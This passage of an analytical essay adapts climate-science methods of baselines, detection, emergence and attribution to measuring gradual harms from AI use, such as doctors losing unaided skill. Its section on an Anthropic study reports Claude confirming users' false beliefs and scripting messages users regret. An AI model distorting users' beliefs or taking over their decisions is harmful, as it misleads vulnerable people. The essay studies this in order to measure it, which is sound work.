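Comparing a forest with a reference level is a form of state reporting. The most developed example of such reporting is the list of essential climate variables maintained by the Global Climate Observing System, an international programme backed by several UN bodies. These variables are physical, chemical or biological quantities that are critical for describing the climate and that scientists can feasibly measure at a reasonable cost. The list has about 55 entries, including sea level, and the programme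 sets requirements for how often and how accurately each should be measured.

Researchers combine satellite measurements of sea level into a global average. The World Meteorological Organization's report on the climate in 2024 put the average rise at 2.1 mm a year for 1993–2002 and 4.7 mm a year for 2015–2024. The rise varies from year to year (NASA expected 4.3 mm for 2024 but reported 5.9 mm), so analysts need statistical methods to separate this variability from the trend.

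A series of annual measurements like this needs no threshold, so an increase too small to harm anyone still counts towards the total. Missing data are also easier to identify, because a year without change still has a value and a gap can only mean that a measurement is missing. In EM-DAT, by contrast, an empty cell may mean either that a disaster had no impact of that kind or that no source reported one.

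State reports need a baseline, so someone has to choose the variable and start measuring it before the change has gone far. They can also leave out losses. The sea-level series, for example, measures the hazard, a rise of 4.7 mm a year, but does not record whose wells have turned salty.

### Registers of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, collects public reports, many of them from the press. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is alleged to have played a part in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Its criteria are much easier to meet than EM-DAT's, because an allegation is enough and there is no minimum number of victims, but they still require an event.

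The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on broader definitions in 2024. It defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the term covers both near misses and lasting dangers.

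In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. They include when the incident occurred, what harm it caused, whom it affected and which AI system was involved. The framework is meant to make reports from different countries comparable, much like the UN's statistical framework for disasters.

The European Union's AI Act makes some reporting compulsory. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

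- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must report such incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, the reporting duty has little practical effect for these systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

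### A profession that can no longer work without AI

Colonoscopy offers a realistic test of these rules. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the tool's introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the decline.

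Suppose, for illustration, that the decline is a real loss of skill and continues nationwide at one percentage point a year. After 15 years, few doctors can do the examination properly without AI. The tool works throughout, so patients with access to it are no worse off than before, and may be better off.

The AI Incident Database would have no entry for this, because no event in those 15 years harms or nearly harms anyone. If the tool then failed for a week and doctors missed several cancers, the editors could record an incident under the date of the failure. The 15 years that made a week's outage dangerous to patients would appear at most as background in the incident's description.

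The OECD definitions do not clearly exclude a profession's loss of skill. The loss is a "circumstance", a term almost as broad as Chin's definition of an event. It is doubtful whether the loss already counts as harm, but it could plausibly lead to injuries during an outage, which would make it an AI hazard. The obstacle is how the OECD collects its data. Its monitor finds incidents and hazards in news articles, and a one-point decline is unlikely to make the news. Someone could still fill in the reporting form, but they would have to pick a date and decide whether the next year's decline was a new hazard or an update to the old one.

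The AI Act excludes the case more firmly. The tool has not malfunctioned, and it is hard to call 15 years of normal operation an incident. A loss of skill is also not one of the four outcomes, at least until it injures a patient. Even then, the provider of a particular system must report the harm once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between that system and the harm. Doctors may have used tools from five companies over the 15 years, and each company could reasonably doubt that its own product was the cause.

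The rules still serve their purpose of helping developers and authorities find faults and prevent them from recurring, and a vague report about declining skills would be of little use for that. But an absence of entries is not evidence that no skills are being lost.

### State reports on AI

Several series already describe the state of AI use. Anthropic's Economic Index, published since 2025, matches samples of conversations with the company's Claude models to occupational tasks. It distinguishes users who hand over a task with little further involvement from those who work through it with the model. The share of conversations in the first group rose from 27% around the end of 2024 to 39% in August 2025. OpenAI has published a study of how people use ChatGPT, and the US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Epoch AI provides a similar series for a single profession by counting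 mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use.

These series measure delegation whether or not it causes harm, and they can be compiled without a specific event. But a company's index covers only its own products. If programmers moved from Claude to a competitor, the proportions in Anthropic's index would change even if programmers overall delegated as much as before. Companies also publish these indexes voluntarily and can change their methods or stop publishing.

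More importantly, none of the series measures what people can still do without AI. Suppose two hospitals use AI in 80% of their colonoscopies. One has its doctors perform the rest unaided and checks their results, while the other leaves the rest to a few older specialists who will soon retire. A usage index would be the same for both, although only the second hospital is losing the skill.

A better state report would include regular tests of unaided performance, of the kind the Polish clinics' data made possible. This is practical in some professions. Airline pilots already have to pass regular simulator checks, and a regulator could publish the average results. It is harder to say what to test in a judge or a teacher. Tests also take time, and clinics may hesitate to withhold a tool that finds more growths, although simulated cases would avoid that problem. The first round matters most because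 it has to take place before many people depend on AI.

### Who is responsible

One objection to state reports is that they name no responsible party. A register of incidents can identify the company that built a system and the one that used it, which helps victims claim compensation and gives companies a reason to be careful. A state report that gives the average skill of a country's doctors, for example, doesn't put any particular person or company under pressure.

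The objection is correct that a single series of measurements cannot show who contributed to a change. This is also true of sea-level measurements, but researchers combine them with emissions inventories, in which governments report how much greenhouse gas their countries release, to estimate each country's contribution. Similarly, AI developers could report usage, and professional bodies could report how well practitioners perform without AI. Linking AI use to changes in skill would be harder than linking emissions to sea-level rise, because an hour of AI use has no fixed effect on skill.

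Some decisions do not require knowing who is responsible for a loss. If doctors' unaided performance is falling, a medical regulator can require them to practise without AI, whichever company's tool caused the decline. Event registers do not always identify a responsible party either. EM-DAT, for example, records what a disaster did and where, but not who built on the flood plain. When many users and several developers each contribute a little to a harm, a register that requires a responsible party for each entry will tend to omit that harm.

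## Detection and time of emergence

Scores on a regular test of doctors' unaided skill would rise and fall for many reasons. If the average drops by two points in a year, doctors may be losing skill, or that year's cases may have been harder. Climate scientists face the same problem with temperature records, and they use two standards to judge whether something has changed. A change is detected when chance is unlikely to explain it, and it has emerged when it is large compared with normal variability.

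### Signal and noise

The signal is the long-term change an analyst is looking for, and the noise is the variation that would occur without it. Much of the noise in temperature records comes from internal fluctuations of the climate, such as El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. Analysts usually measure noise as a standard deviation, which describes how far individual years typically lie from the average. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two:

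S/N = (recent average − baseline average) / standard deviation of yearly values

The time of emergence is the year in which this ratio passes a chosen threshold, often 1 or 2.

In an invented example, a tropical region has warmed by 1°C and its yearly temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.4°C, so the ratio of warming to variability is 2.5. An Arctic region has warmed by 2.4°C with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, so its ratio is 1.6. At a threshold of 2, warming has emerged in the tropics but not in the Arctic. Chen, Rojas and colleagues describe a similar real pattern in *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report on climate science. The Arctic has warmed most, but its temperatures also vary most, so the change is clearer in the tropics.

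The ratio matters because people and ecosystems are used to a certain range of conditions. *Changes to population-based emergence of climate change from CMIP5 to CMIP6* (Douglas, Harrington and colleagues, 2022) uses names from earlier research for four levels of the ratio. A climate is "unusual" above a ratio of 1, "unfamiliar" above 2, "unknown" above 3 and "inconceivable" above 5.

Noise can hide a signal for a long time. Chen and colleagues describe 100 runs of one climate model with identical greenhouse gas levels but different internal fluctuations. Global temperature rose over the long term in every run, but fell in some between 2011 and 2021. For British summers and Arctic sea ice, fluctuations could mask or exaggerate the long-term trend for more than 20 years.

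### Choosing a baseline

The baseline is the period against which an analyst measures change. The Paris Agreement aims to limit warming relative to "pre-industrial levels", which the IPCC approximates with the average for 1850–1900. It chose these years mainly because permanent weather stations and ship measurements began to cover most of the globe around 1850, and simulations of the historical climate also start then.

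Human influence had already begun by the baseline period. Carbon dioxide rose from about 278 to 285 parts per million between 1750 and 1850, mostly because of changes in land use. Chen and colleagues estimate that the world warmed by about 0.1°C between 1750 and the baseline period, with a range from −0.1°C to 0.3°C. The IPCC leaves this warming out of its figure for global warming because the estimate is so uncertain and because earlier reports used the later baseline.

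A baseline also has to be long enough to average out unusual years. The World Meteorological Organization uses 30-year periods to define "climate normals", the conditions people can expect in a particular place. Other baselines usually run for 20 to 50 years.

The choice of baseline can change whether a signal counts as having emerged. The years 1986–2005 were 0.69°C warmer than 1850–1900, so warming of 1.5°C relative to the older baseline is 0.81°C relative to the newer one. In a region that warmed at the global rate and had noise of 0.5°C (an invented figure), the signal-to-noise ratio would be 3 with the older baseline and 1.6 with the newer. An analyst using a threshold of 2 would therefore report emergence only with the older baseline.

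Both baselines are valid. The older one shows how far the climate has moved since industrialisation, and Douglas and colleagues chose 1986–2005 partly because many people alive today remember it. Chen and colleagues write that there is usually no perfect baseline and recommend checking how much a result depends on the choice.

### Detection without emergence

The IPCC uses "detection" to mean showing that the climate, or something the climate affects, has changed in a defined statistical sense. A common criterion is that internal variability alone would have had less than a 10% chance of producing the change. Identifying the cause is a separate step, called attribution.

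A change can be detectable long before it emerges, because averaging over many years makes small changes visible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wettest day of the year in some region brings an average of 50 mm of rain over 30 years, with a standard deviation of 10 mm. Over the next 30 years the average is 56 mm. The signal-to-noise ratio is 6/10 = 0.6, so the change has not emerged even at a threshold of 1. But if the years are independent, the difference between the two 30-year averages has a standard error of 10 × √(2/30) = 2.6 mm. The observed difference is 2.3 times the standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 2% of the time. The analyst has therefore detected heavier rain, although most years still fall within the old range.

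Confusion between the two standards led to a public dispute in 2025. In July, the US Department of Energy released a climate science report by a working group of five authors. Dessler and Kopp (2025), in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, judged that the DOE report misrepresented the evidence. One of the DOE report's arguments relied on an IPCC table that showed no emergence so far of changes in river floods, heavy rain, drought, fire weather, severe windstorms or tropical cyclones. The working group concluded that it was "not currently possible to attribute changes in most extreme weather types" to human influence.

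Dessler pointed out in October, in *Is this the most embarrassing error in the DOE Climate Working Group*, that the table was about emergence, not detection or attribution. Another chapter of the same IPCC report found that humans had probably caused most of the observed increase in heavy rain over land. The working group had noticed the difference between the two chapters and presumed that it came from different judgments of the evidence. But both findings can be correct, as the rainfall example shows.

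Pielke, in *Bunk from the Brink*, replied that Dessler was the one who did not understand the science. Dessler had mistakenly defined emergence as a change that exceeds the full range of pre-industrial values, and later corrected the threshold to the standard deviation. The mistake does not affect his main objection, because detection does not require a change to exceed either threshold. Rice (2025), in *Emergence vs Detection & Attribution*, also pointed out that scientists can detect a trend and attribute it to humans before it emerges. The IPCC's definitions support Dessler and Rice on this point.

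Chen and colleagues advise scientists to state the signal-to-noise ratio whenever possible, as in "the signal has emerged at the level of S/N >2", instead of a yes or no. The IPCC does this in a map of regional warming, which specifies a threshold of two and shows results for two temperature datasets. Readers can easily mistake "not emerged" for "not changed", but they are less likely to misread a ratio of 0.6 that way.

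### When warming emerged on land

To find out when a region's warming emerged, researchers need to know how its temperature has changed and how much it would have varied without human influence. In *Early and widespread emergence of regional warming*, Shaw and Lenssen (2025) used weather observations to measure the change and control simulations, which are long runs of a climate model under constant pre-industrial conditions, to estimate the variation. The simulations they used covered between 500 and 2,000 years.

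They calculated the trend over every stretch of 3 to 120 years in these simulations, which gave them the range of trends that internal variability can produce. They then calculated the observed trend in each region from the start of its reliable record, adding one year at a time. They considered warming to have emerged once the observed trend rose above the 95% range of simulated trends and stayed there.

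Old temperature records have gaps and errors, so Shaw and Lenssen used two datasets that each provide 200 plausible versions of the past. Combining these with four climate models gave 2 × 200 × 4 = 1,600 estimates for each region. They counted warming as having emerged only when 95% of the estimates agreed. By this strict definition, it had emerged over more than half of the world's land by 2000 and more than 90% by 2020. The exception was Antarctica, which had too few data. On a finer grid the share was 74%, because temperatures vary more in small areas.

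Under the strict definition, uncertainty in the measurements and models delayed emergence, relative to the median estimate, by more than ten years on 75% of the land and by more than 20 years on 35%. Many of the longest delays were in the Global South, where weather records are sparser, so a late date can reflect poor records as well as slow warming. The strict definition also prevented a false alarm in eastern North America, where an early warm spell turned out to be temporary.

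Shaw and Lenssen test whether a trend is larger than chance would produce. They call their result emergence, but it is closer to what the IPCC defines as detection. Their 90% is therefore not comparable with the share of land where warming has passed a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 or 2.

Averaging over a larger region reduces noise, but it also dilutes a signal that is present only in some places. Bugajski, Pedersen and Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming*, looked for places where warming is speeding up. They found at least a 90% probability of acceleration in 13.6% of grid cells using data for 1970–1990, and in 39.7% using the full record. They argue that a global average can delay detection because it mixes these places with others where acceleration is weak or absent. Similarly, a national average of professional skill could stay level while skill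 in one profession declined.

Their results also depend on the threshold. At a probability threshold of 50%, the share of cells that pass rises from 46.4% to 70.3%. The 46.4% figure is not evidence of acceleration, because about half of the cells would pass by chance even if warming were not accelerating anywhere.

### How many years of data a trend needs

Before starting a series of measurements, an analyst can estimate how long it will take to detect a trend. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, provide a formula for monthly data, which they apply to ozone and ultraviolet radiation. It uses three quantities:

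- ω, the trend per year
- σ, the standard deviation of the monthly noise
- φ, the autocorrelation, or how strongly one month's deviation carries over into the next (0 means not at all)

After n years, the standard error of the estimated trend is approximately

(σ / n^(3/2)) · √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))

An analyst who wants 95% confidence accepts a trend if the estimate is more than twice its standard error. Because the estimate itself varies, the true trend has to be about 3.3 times the standard error to have a 90% chance of passing this test. Setting ω equal to 3.3 standard errors and solving for n gives

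n = [(3.3σ / |ω|) · √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

A hypothetical survey tests a sample of doctors working without AI every month and scores them out of 100. The noise is 2 points, the autocorrelation is 0.3, and skill falls by 1 point a year. The detection time is then n = (6.6 × 1.36)^(2/3), or about 4.3 years. If skill falls by only half a point a year, detection takes about 6.9 years. The table shows how other changes to the survey would affect the result. The last row uses the formula adapted to yearly data.

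| Survey | Years to detect the decline |
|---|---|
| As described | 4.3 |
| Half the trend | 6.9 |
| No autocorrelation | 3.5 |
| New version of the test introduced halfway through | almost 7 |
| The same number of doctors per round, but one round a year | about 8 |

An analyst who ignored the autocorrelation would expect an answer after 3.5 years and be overconfident in it. Detection takes longer if a new test is introduced, because the analyst has to separate any jump in the scores from the trend. Weatherhead and colleagues found that changing instruments halfway through a series increases the years needed by roughly 50%. They show that running both instruments side by side for a while reduces this increase, though they recommend no single remedy. A survey could likewise give some doctors both versions of the test. Ignoring the change would be worse than the delay, because lower scores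 on a harder test would look like a loss of skill.

These figures are only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate them. For one series of ozone measurements, the formula gives 13.6 years, but the range would be 9 to 20 years if the autocorrelation were estimated from only two years of data. The formula also assumes a steady trend, whereas skill might change little for several years and then fall quickly as experienced doctors retire.

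Four years is also much longer than the few months in which many mathematicians took up AI in 2026. A survey could detect a large effect on skill sooner, but even if it began when a profession started using AI, the profession could easily come to depend on AI before the survey detected a moderate decline.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to measure disempowerment in real AI use. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

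The study considers people disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values. Losing a skill does not count unless the skill is needed for one of these. A single conversation rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for it in three forms:

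- **reality distortion**, for example when Claude confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy against them
- **value judgement distortion**, when a user lets Claude decide who is right or wrong
- **action distortion**, when a user hands over personal decisions or sends messages that Claude has scripted

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four factors that might increase the risk: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability.

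Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common form, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs of severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

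The 0.076% figure is very sensitive to classification errors. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a moderate case rated as severe would also fall within that margin. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 conversations as severe (an invented error rate), those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues say their method does not give precise estimates.

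The study also found signs that some users had actually been disempowered. In about 0.048% of conversations, users adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% they acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never return to the conversation to say so.

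In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they did not realise the beliefs were false. User satisfaction is therefore a poor indicator of this kind of harm.

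Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers also sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 to look for a trend. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The researchers do not know why the rate rose. People used Claude more for high-risk subjects such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released two new models in May, but the rate rose over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have been rating conversations. For example, as models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer users may have given ratings to complain about them, leaving a larger share of personal conversations in the sample.

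By the standards of climate science, this is weak evidence of a lasting trend. The large sample keeps random sampling error small, but the noise also includes any month-to-month variation caused by the seasons, the news or changes to the app, and one year is too short to show how large that variation is. With an autocorrelation of 0.3, as in the invented survey, the formula implies that a trend can be reliably detected within one year only if the yearly change is at least about 4.5 times the monthly noise. The rise in 2025 may have been that large, but nobody has measured the noise.

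The researchers applied the same classifier to the whole year, so the rise is not the result of a new measuring instrument. But a change in who rates conversations can still give a false picture of the trend, just as accurate temperature readings can mislead when a weather station is moved to a warmer part of town.

### A baseline for AI

Few data series on the use or effects of AI chatbots begin before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The week in December 2025 could be a baseline for later studies of Claude, but by then hundreds of millions of people were already using AI.

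For skills, an assessor could take a baseline from older records kept for other purposes, such as exam results or the rate at which clinics find growths in the bowel. The best years to use are not obvious, because the pandemic disrupted schools and hospitals from 2020, which would make an average of 2020–2022 a poor guide to normal conditions. An average of 2010–2019 avoids this problem, although people were already relying on navigation apps and recommendation algorithms in those years. Like the IPCC's 1850–1900 baseline, it would be a compromise, early enough to predate most of the change and late enough to have good data.

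As with temperature, the choice of baseline could decide whether a loss counts as having emerged. In an invented example, average unaided skill in some profession was 80 points in the 2010s, is 77 in 2026 and falls to 70 by 2032, with a yearly standard deviation of 4 points. The signal-to-noise ratio in 2032 is 2.5 against the 2010s baseline and 1.75 against the 2026 baseline, so at a threshold of 2 the loss has emerged only against the earlier one. A company that wanted to play down the loss could choose the later baseline. Assessors can guard against this by agreeing on a baseline in advance and reporting the ratio for more than one.

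Archives are another possible source. Climate scientists use tree rings and corals to reconstruct temperatures from before the first thermometers, and researchers could similarly assess essays, computer code or legal opinions from before 2022. But comparing these with later work is useful only if the later work was also done without AI, which is now hard to verify. It would be more reliable to give today's students an old exam under supervision and compare their results with the original ones.

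The noise is harder to establish than the baseline, because nobody can simulate a thousand years of society without AI. Assessors would have to estimate it from the historical record, as some climate researchers do. Shaw and Lenssen note that internal variability is difficult to capture this way when records are short. Ten years of exam results would show how much scores usually change from year to year, but not how they respond to a rare event such as a long recession or a major school reform.

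Groups that have not yet adopted AI could serve as a comparison. If unaided skill varies as much among them as among adopters, the variation is probably noise. But these groups may differ from early adopters in other ways, and there will be fewer of them every year.

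## Attribution of a gradual change to its causes

Detecting a change does not explain it. If doctors' unaided test scores fall for ten years, AI may be responsible, but so may shorter training, older patients or staff shortages. Attribution means estimating how much each cause contributed. This requires a counterfactual, what would have happened without the cause in question. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so it has to be constructed, and climate researchers have four main ways of doing this.

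### Fingerprinting

Scientists cannot run a controlled experiment on the Earth's climate, which would be the surest way to find out what is warming the planet. The IPCC (2007) explains that they must instead show that the observed change fits the expected effects of the known causes, and that it does not fit plausible explanations that leave out an important cause.

They first use climate models to simulate the effect of each cause separately. The simulated pattern of change across regions, altitudes or years is that cause's fingerprint. Greenhouse gases, for example, warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. A regression then finds the combination of fingerprints that best matches the observations:

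observed change = β₁ × (greenhouse gas pattern) + β₂ × (solar pattern) + noise

The table gives an invented example with only two measurements.

| | Simulated effect of greenhouse gases | Simulated effect of the sun | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower atmosphere | +1.0°C | +0.2°C | +1.0°C |
| Stratosphere | −1.5°C | +0.3°C | −1.2°C |

The observations match if β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.5. Greenhouse gases then account for 0.9°C of the warming in the lower atmosphere and the sun for 0.1°C. The sun alone could not explain the observations, because no multiple of its pattern warms one layer and cools the other.

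Real studies use many regions and years, and natural fluctuations make the match inexact. Researchers usually estimate these fluctuations from control simulations, like those that Shaw and Lenssen used to find when warming emerged. Suppose the resulting ranges are 0.7 to 1.1 for β₁ (greenhouse gases) and −0.3 to 1.3 for β₂ (the sun). The range for greenhouse gases excludes 0, so they contributed to the change, and it includes 1, so the model simulated about the right amount of warming. The range for the sun includes 0, so its contribution can't be distinguished from noise.

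The method has trouble separating causes with similar fingerprints, and omitting a cause can inflate the estimates for the others. As a check, analysts compare the variation the regression leaves unexplained with the variation in the control simulations. The IPCC does not consider an analysis credible if the unexplained part is implausibly large. But an analysis that omits a cause could still pass this check if the cause's pattern resembled one already in the regression, so the final assessment also depends on expert judgement.

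### Event attribution

Event attribution compares the probability of an event with and without a cause. Suppose that a heatwave of 40°C has a 5% chance of occurring in any year in today's climate, and that models give it a 1% chance in a climate without human influence. The probability ratio is 5/1 = 5. The attributable fraction is

1 − (probability without the cause / probability with it) = 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8

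In the long run, four out of five such heatwaves would not have happened without human influence. Nobody can tell which four.

Some researchers multiply this fraction by the losses from an event. *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change* (2023) did so for 185 events and attributed $260.8 billion of damage to climate change, 53% of the recorded total. Storms accounted for more than 64% of the attributed damage.

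Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, caution that the attributable fraction is not necessarily suitable for human losses, which often depend on an event's intensity rather than its probability. If the 40°C heatwave cost $100 million, using the fraction would attribute $80 million to climate change. This treats the alternative to that heatwave as no heatwave, but a cooler climate also has heatwaves. If an equally rare heatwave in the cooler climate would have reached 38.5°C and cost $70 million, then by this comparison climate change added only $30 million.

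People also tend to ask about the cause of an event because it was extreme. The IPCC warned in 2007 that choosing events this way makes it hard to judge their statistical significance from the same observations.

### Sea-level rise in the damage from Hurricane Sandy

Researchers can study coastal floods without estimating how probable the storm was. *Economic damages from Hurricane Sandy attributable to sea level rise* (Strauss, Orton and colleagues, 2021) takes the 2012 hurricane as given and estimates how much less damage it would have done if the sea had been lower.

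They first combined two kinds of estimate and found that human-caused climate change had raised the sea around New York by 9.6 cm between 1900 and 2012, with a range of 5.6 to 15.6 cm. They excluded sinking land, which also raises the water level relative to the shore. Then they simulated Sandy's flood at the actual sea level and at a series of lower ones, and used a damage model to estimate losses from the depth of water in each place.

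Without the human-caused rise, modelled damage was 13% lower. Strauss and colleagues applied this percentage to the $62.5 billion in costs that New York, New Jersey and Connecticut had reported, and got about $8.1 billion, with a range of $4.7 billion to $14 billion. Some of this damage was in places, home to about 71,000 people, that the flood would not otherwise have reached. The rest came from deeper water in places that would have flooded anyway.

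The estimate is probably a lower bound for the effect of climate change on Sandy's damage, because it leaves out any influence on the storm's strength or path. Shares calculated this way can also add up to more than 100%. Removing the storm would have prevented all of the damage, and removing the human-caused sea-level rise would have prevented 13% of it. These shares add up to 113% because $8.1 billion of the damage required both causes.

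The same design could in principle measure how a gradual increase in dependence on AI changes the harm from a long outage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital group loses its AI tools for three weeks and 1,000 patients receive a late diagnosis. Analysts simulate the same outage with staff numbers and skill at unaided work set to their 2022 levels, and find 700 late diagnoses. The other 300, or 30%, are attributable to the decline in what the hospitals can do without AI.

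To run that simulation, the analysts would need to know how delays depend on skill and staffing. They could learn this from drills in which staff work without AI. They would also have to decide how many patients to include, because AI may have allowed the hospitals to take on more patients than their 2022 staff could have treated even on a normal day. Strauss and colleagues faced a similar choice and kept the buildings of 2012 in every simulation.

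The result would cover only the harm that appears during an outage. It would leave out, for example, errors that doctors miss on ordinary days because they can no longer check the AI's work. Similarly, the Sandy study doesn't count wells that turned salty before the storm.

### Impact attribution

Impact attribution estimates how much a change in climate has altered something that people or nature depend on, such as harvests or fish stocks. *IPCC definitions*, on the climate impacts website ISIpedia, reproduces the method's central definition, in which an observed impact is the difference between a system's actual state and its state in a counterfactual without climate change.

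The counterfactual can change over time. Suppose that wheat yields in a region rise from 4 to 5 tonnes per hectare over 30 years, but that better seed and more fertiliser would have raised them to 5.5 tonnes in an unchanged climate. Climate change has then reduced yields by half a tonne per hectare, even though they rose. A before-and-after comparison would have shown a gain of one tonne per hectare.

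Researchers who study the climate itself mostly have to separate human influence from natural fluctuations. Those who study harvests also have to separate the effects of climate from those of other drivers, such as land use, irrigation and prices. Adaptation makes this harder, because farmers who switch to hardier crops reduce the losses that researchers are trying to measure.

Knowing how a system responds to weather is also not enough to explain a long-term trend. A study may show that one hot summer reduces the harvest by 10%, but farmers may respond differently to 30 years of gradual warming. The IPCC therefore treats sensitivity to weather as a separate question from what caused a long-term trend.

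### Source attribution

Source attribution traces harm back to particular emitters. Callahan and Mankin use it to meet a common legal test of causation, under which a claimant has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the defendant's actions. Their calculation covers 111 producers of oil, gas and coal, and includes the emissions from burning the fuel they sold. For each company, it has four steps:

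1. Simulate global temperature with all emissions, then again without the company's emissions.
2. Convert the difference into a change in the five hottest days of the year in each region.
3. Use past data on heat and economic growth to estimate how much income each region lost.
4. Repeat the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values for the uncertain quantities.

Chevron's emissions account for about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020. The extreme heat those emissions caused from 1991 to 2020 cost the world an estimated $1.98 trillion (range $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion). The estimate for all 111 companies is $28 trillion (range $12 trillion to $49 trillion). Tropical regions, which contributed least to the warming, suffered disproportionate losses.

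The losses attributed to an emitter depend partly on the year the count starts, a choice that science can't settle. For a company responsible for 5% of global emissions, attributable losses are $4.2 trillion counting from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first successful projection of global warming, and $2.5 trillion from 1990, when a scientific consensus on climate change was forming.

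The calculation also changes only the climate and holds everything else constant, including the oil trade. If Chevron had never existed, other companies would probably have sold some of the same oil. The $1.98 trillion is therefore the harm from emissions attributed to Chevron, not how much richer the world would be without the company. The same issue would arise for AI, perhaps more sharply, because if one developer had withheld a chatbot, many of its users would have turned to a competitor's.

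Callahan and Mankin argue that science is no longer an obstacle to climate liability, but they accept that courts may still reject claims for other reasons. According to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025), only a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded by May 2025, and none had led to liability damages.

In a July 2025 advisory opinion on the obligations of states, the International Court of Justice noted that lawyers and scientists use "attribution" differently. Scientists use it when discussing causes, whereas in the law of state responsibility it means assigning an act or omission to a state. A state can be responsible for a wrongful act even if the act caused no damage, but a claim for reparation by another state requires causation.

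The court kept its existing standard for causation, which requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. It rejected the argument by some participants in the proceedings that causation is impossible to establish for a harm as diffuse as climate change, and the argument by others that the court should presume it. The court divided the question into two parts. The first is whether human-caused climate change is responsible for a given event or trend, which science can often answer. The second is how much of the damage is attributable to a particular state, which courts have to decide case by case. Foster (2025), a legal scholar, reads this as a sketch of how causation could be established.

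Under the opinion, an injured state can bring a claim against one responsible state without involving the rest, so the existence of other contributors is no defence. The court also held that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters. A comparable duty for AI would let a claimant point to a government's failure to regulate instead of tracing harm through millions of users. But the court relied on scientists' ability to determine each state's total emissions, and no comparable accounts exist for AI.

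### What the methods require

The climate methods depend on three things:

- a measured history of the cause, such as yearly emissions of carbon dioxide
- a model of how the cause produces the effect
- an estimate of how much the outcome would vary without the cause

AI developers have detailed records of how people use their products, so researchers could trace the history of AI use if developers shared those records. The harder problem is that AI use is not independent of the outcomes researchers want to explain. A hospital may buy an AI tool because it has too few experienced doctors. If the shortage then causes its doctors' unaided performance to decline, a regression could wrongly attribute the decline to the tool. Climate scientists hardly have this problem, because a warm year does little to change how much carbon dioxide people emit.

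The model is the weakest part of the analogy, because no theory predicts how much skill a doctor loses per hundred examinations with AI. In climate science, physics allows researchers to calculate roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, independently of temperature records. Researchers studying AI could still look for a rough fingerprint. If AI is responsible for a loss of skill, the loss should be greatest in tasks that AI does well, begin after people adopt it, and appear mainly in unaided work. Losses from pandemic disruption would start in 2020 and also affect tasks that AI cannot do. Researchers could use these differences to judge which explanation is more likely, but without a predicted size for the effect they could not test whether the scaling factor is close to 1.

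Researchers would struggle to define even a rough fingerprint for the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a regression that adds up separate effects would not capture the feedback between income and political influence. Researchers would also have to estimate natural variation from short historical records.

### Trials and staggered adoption

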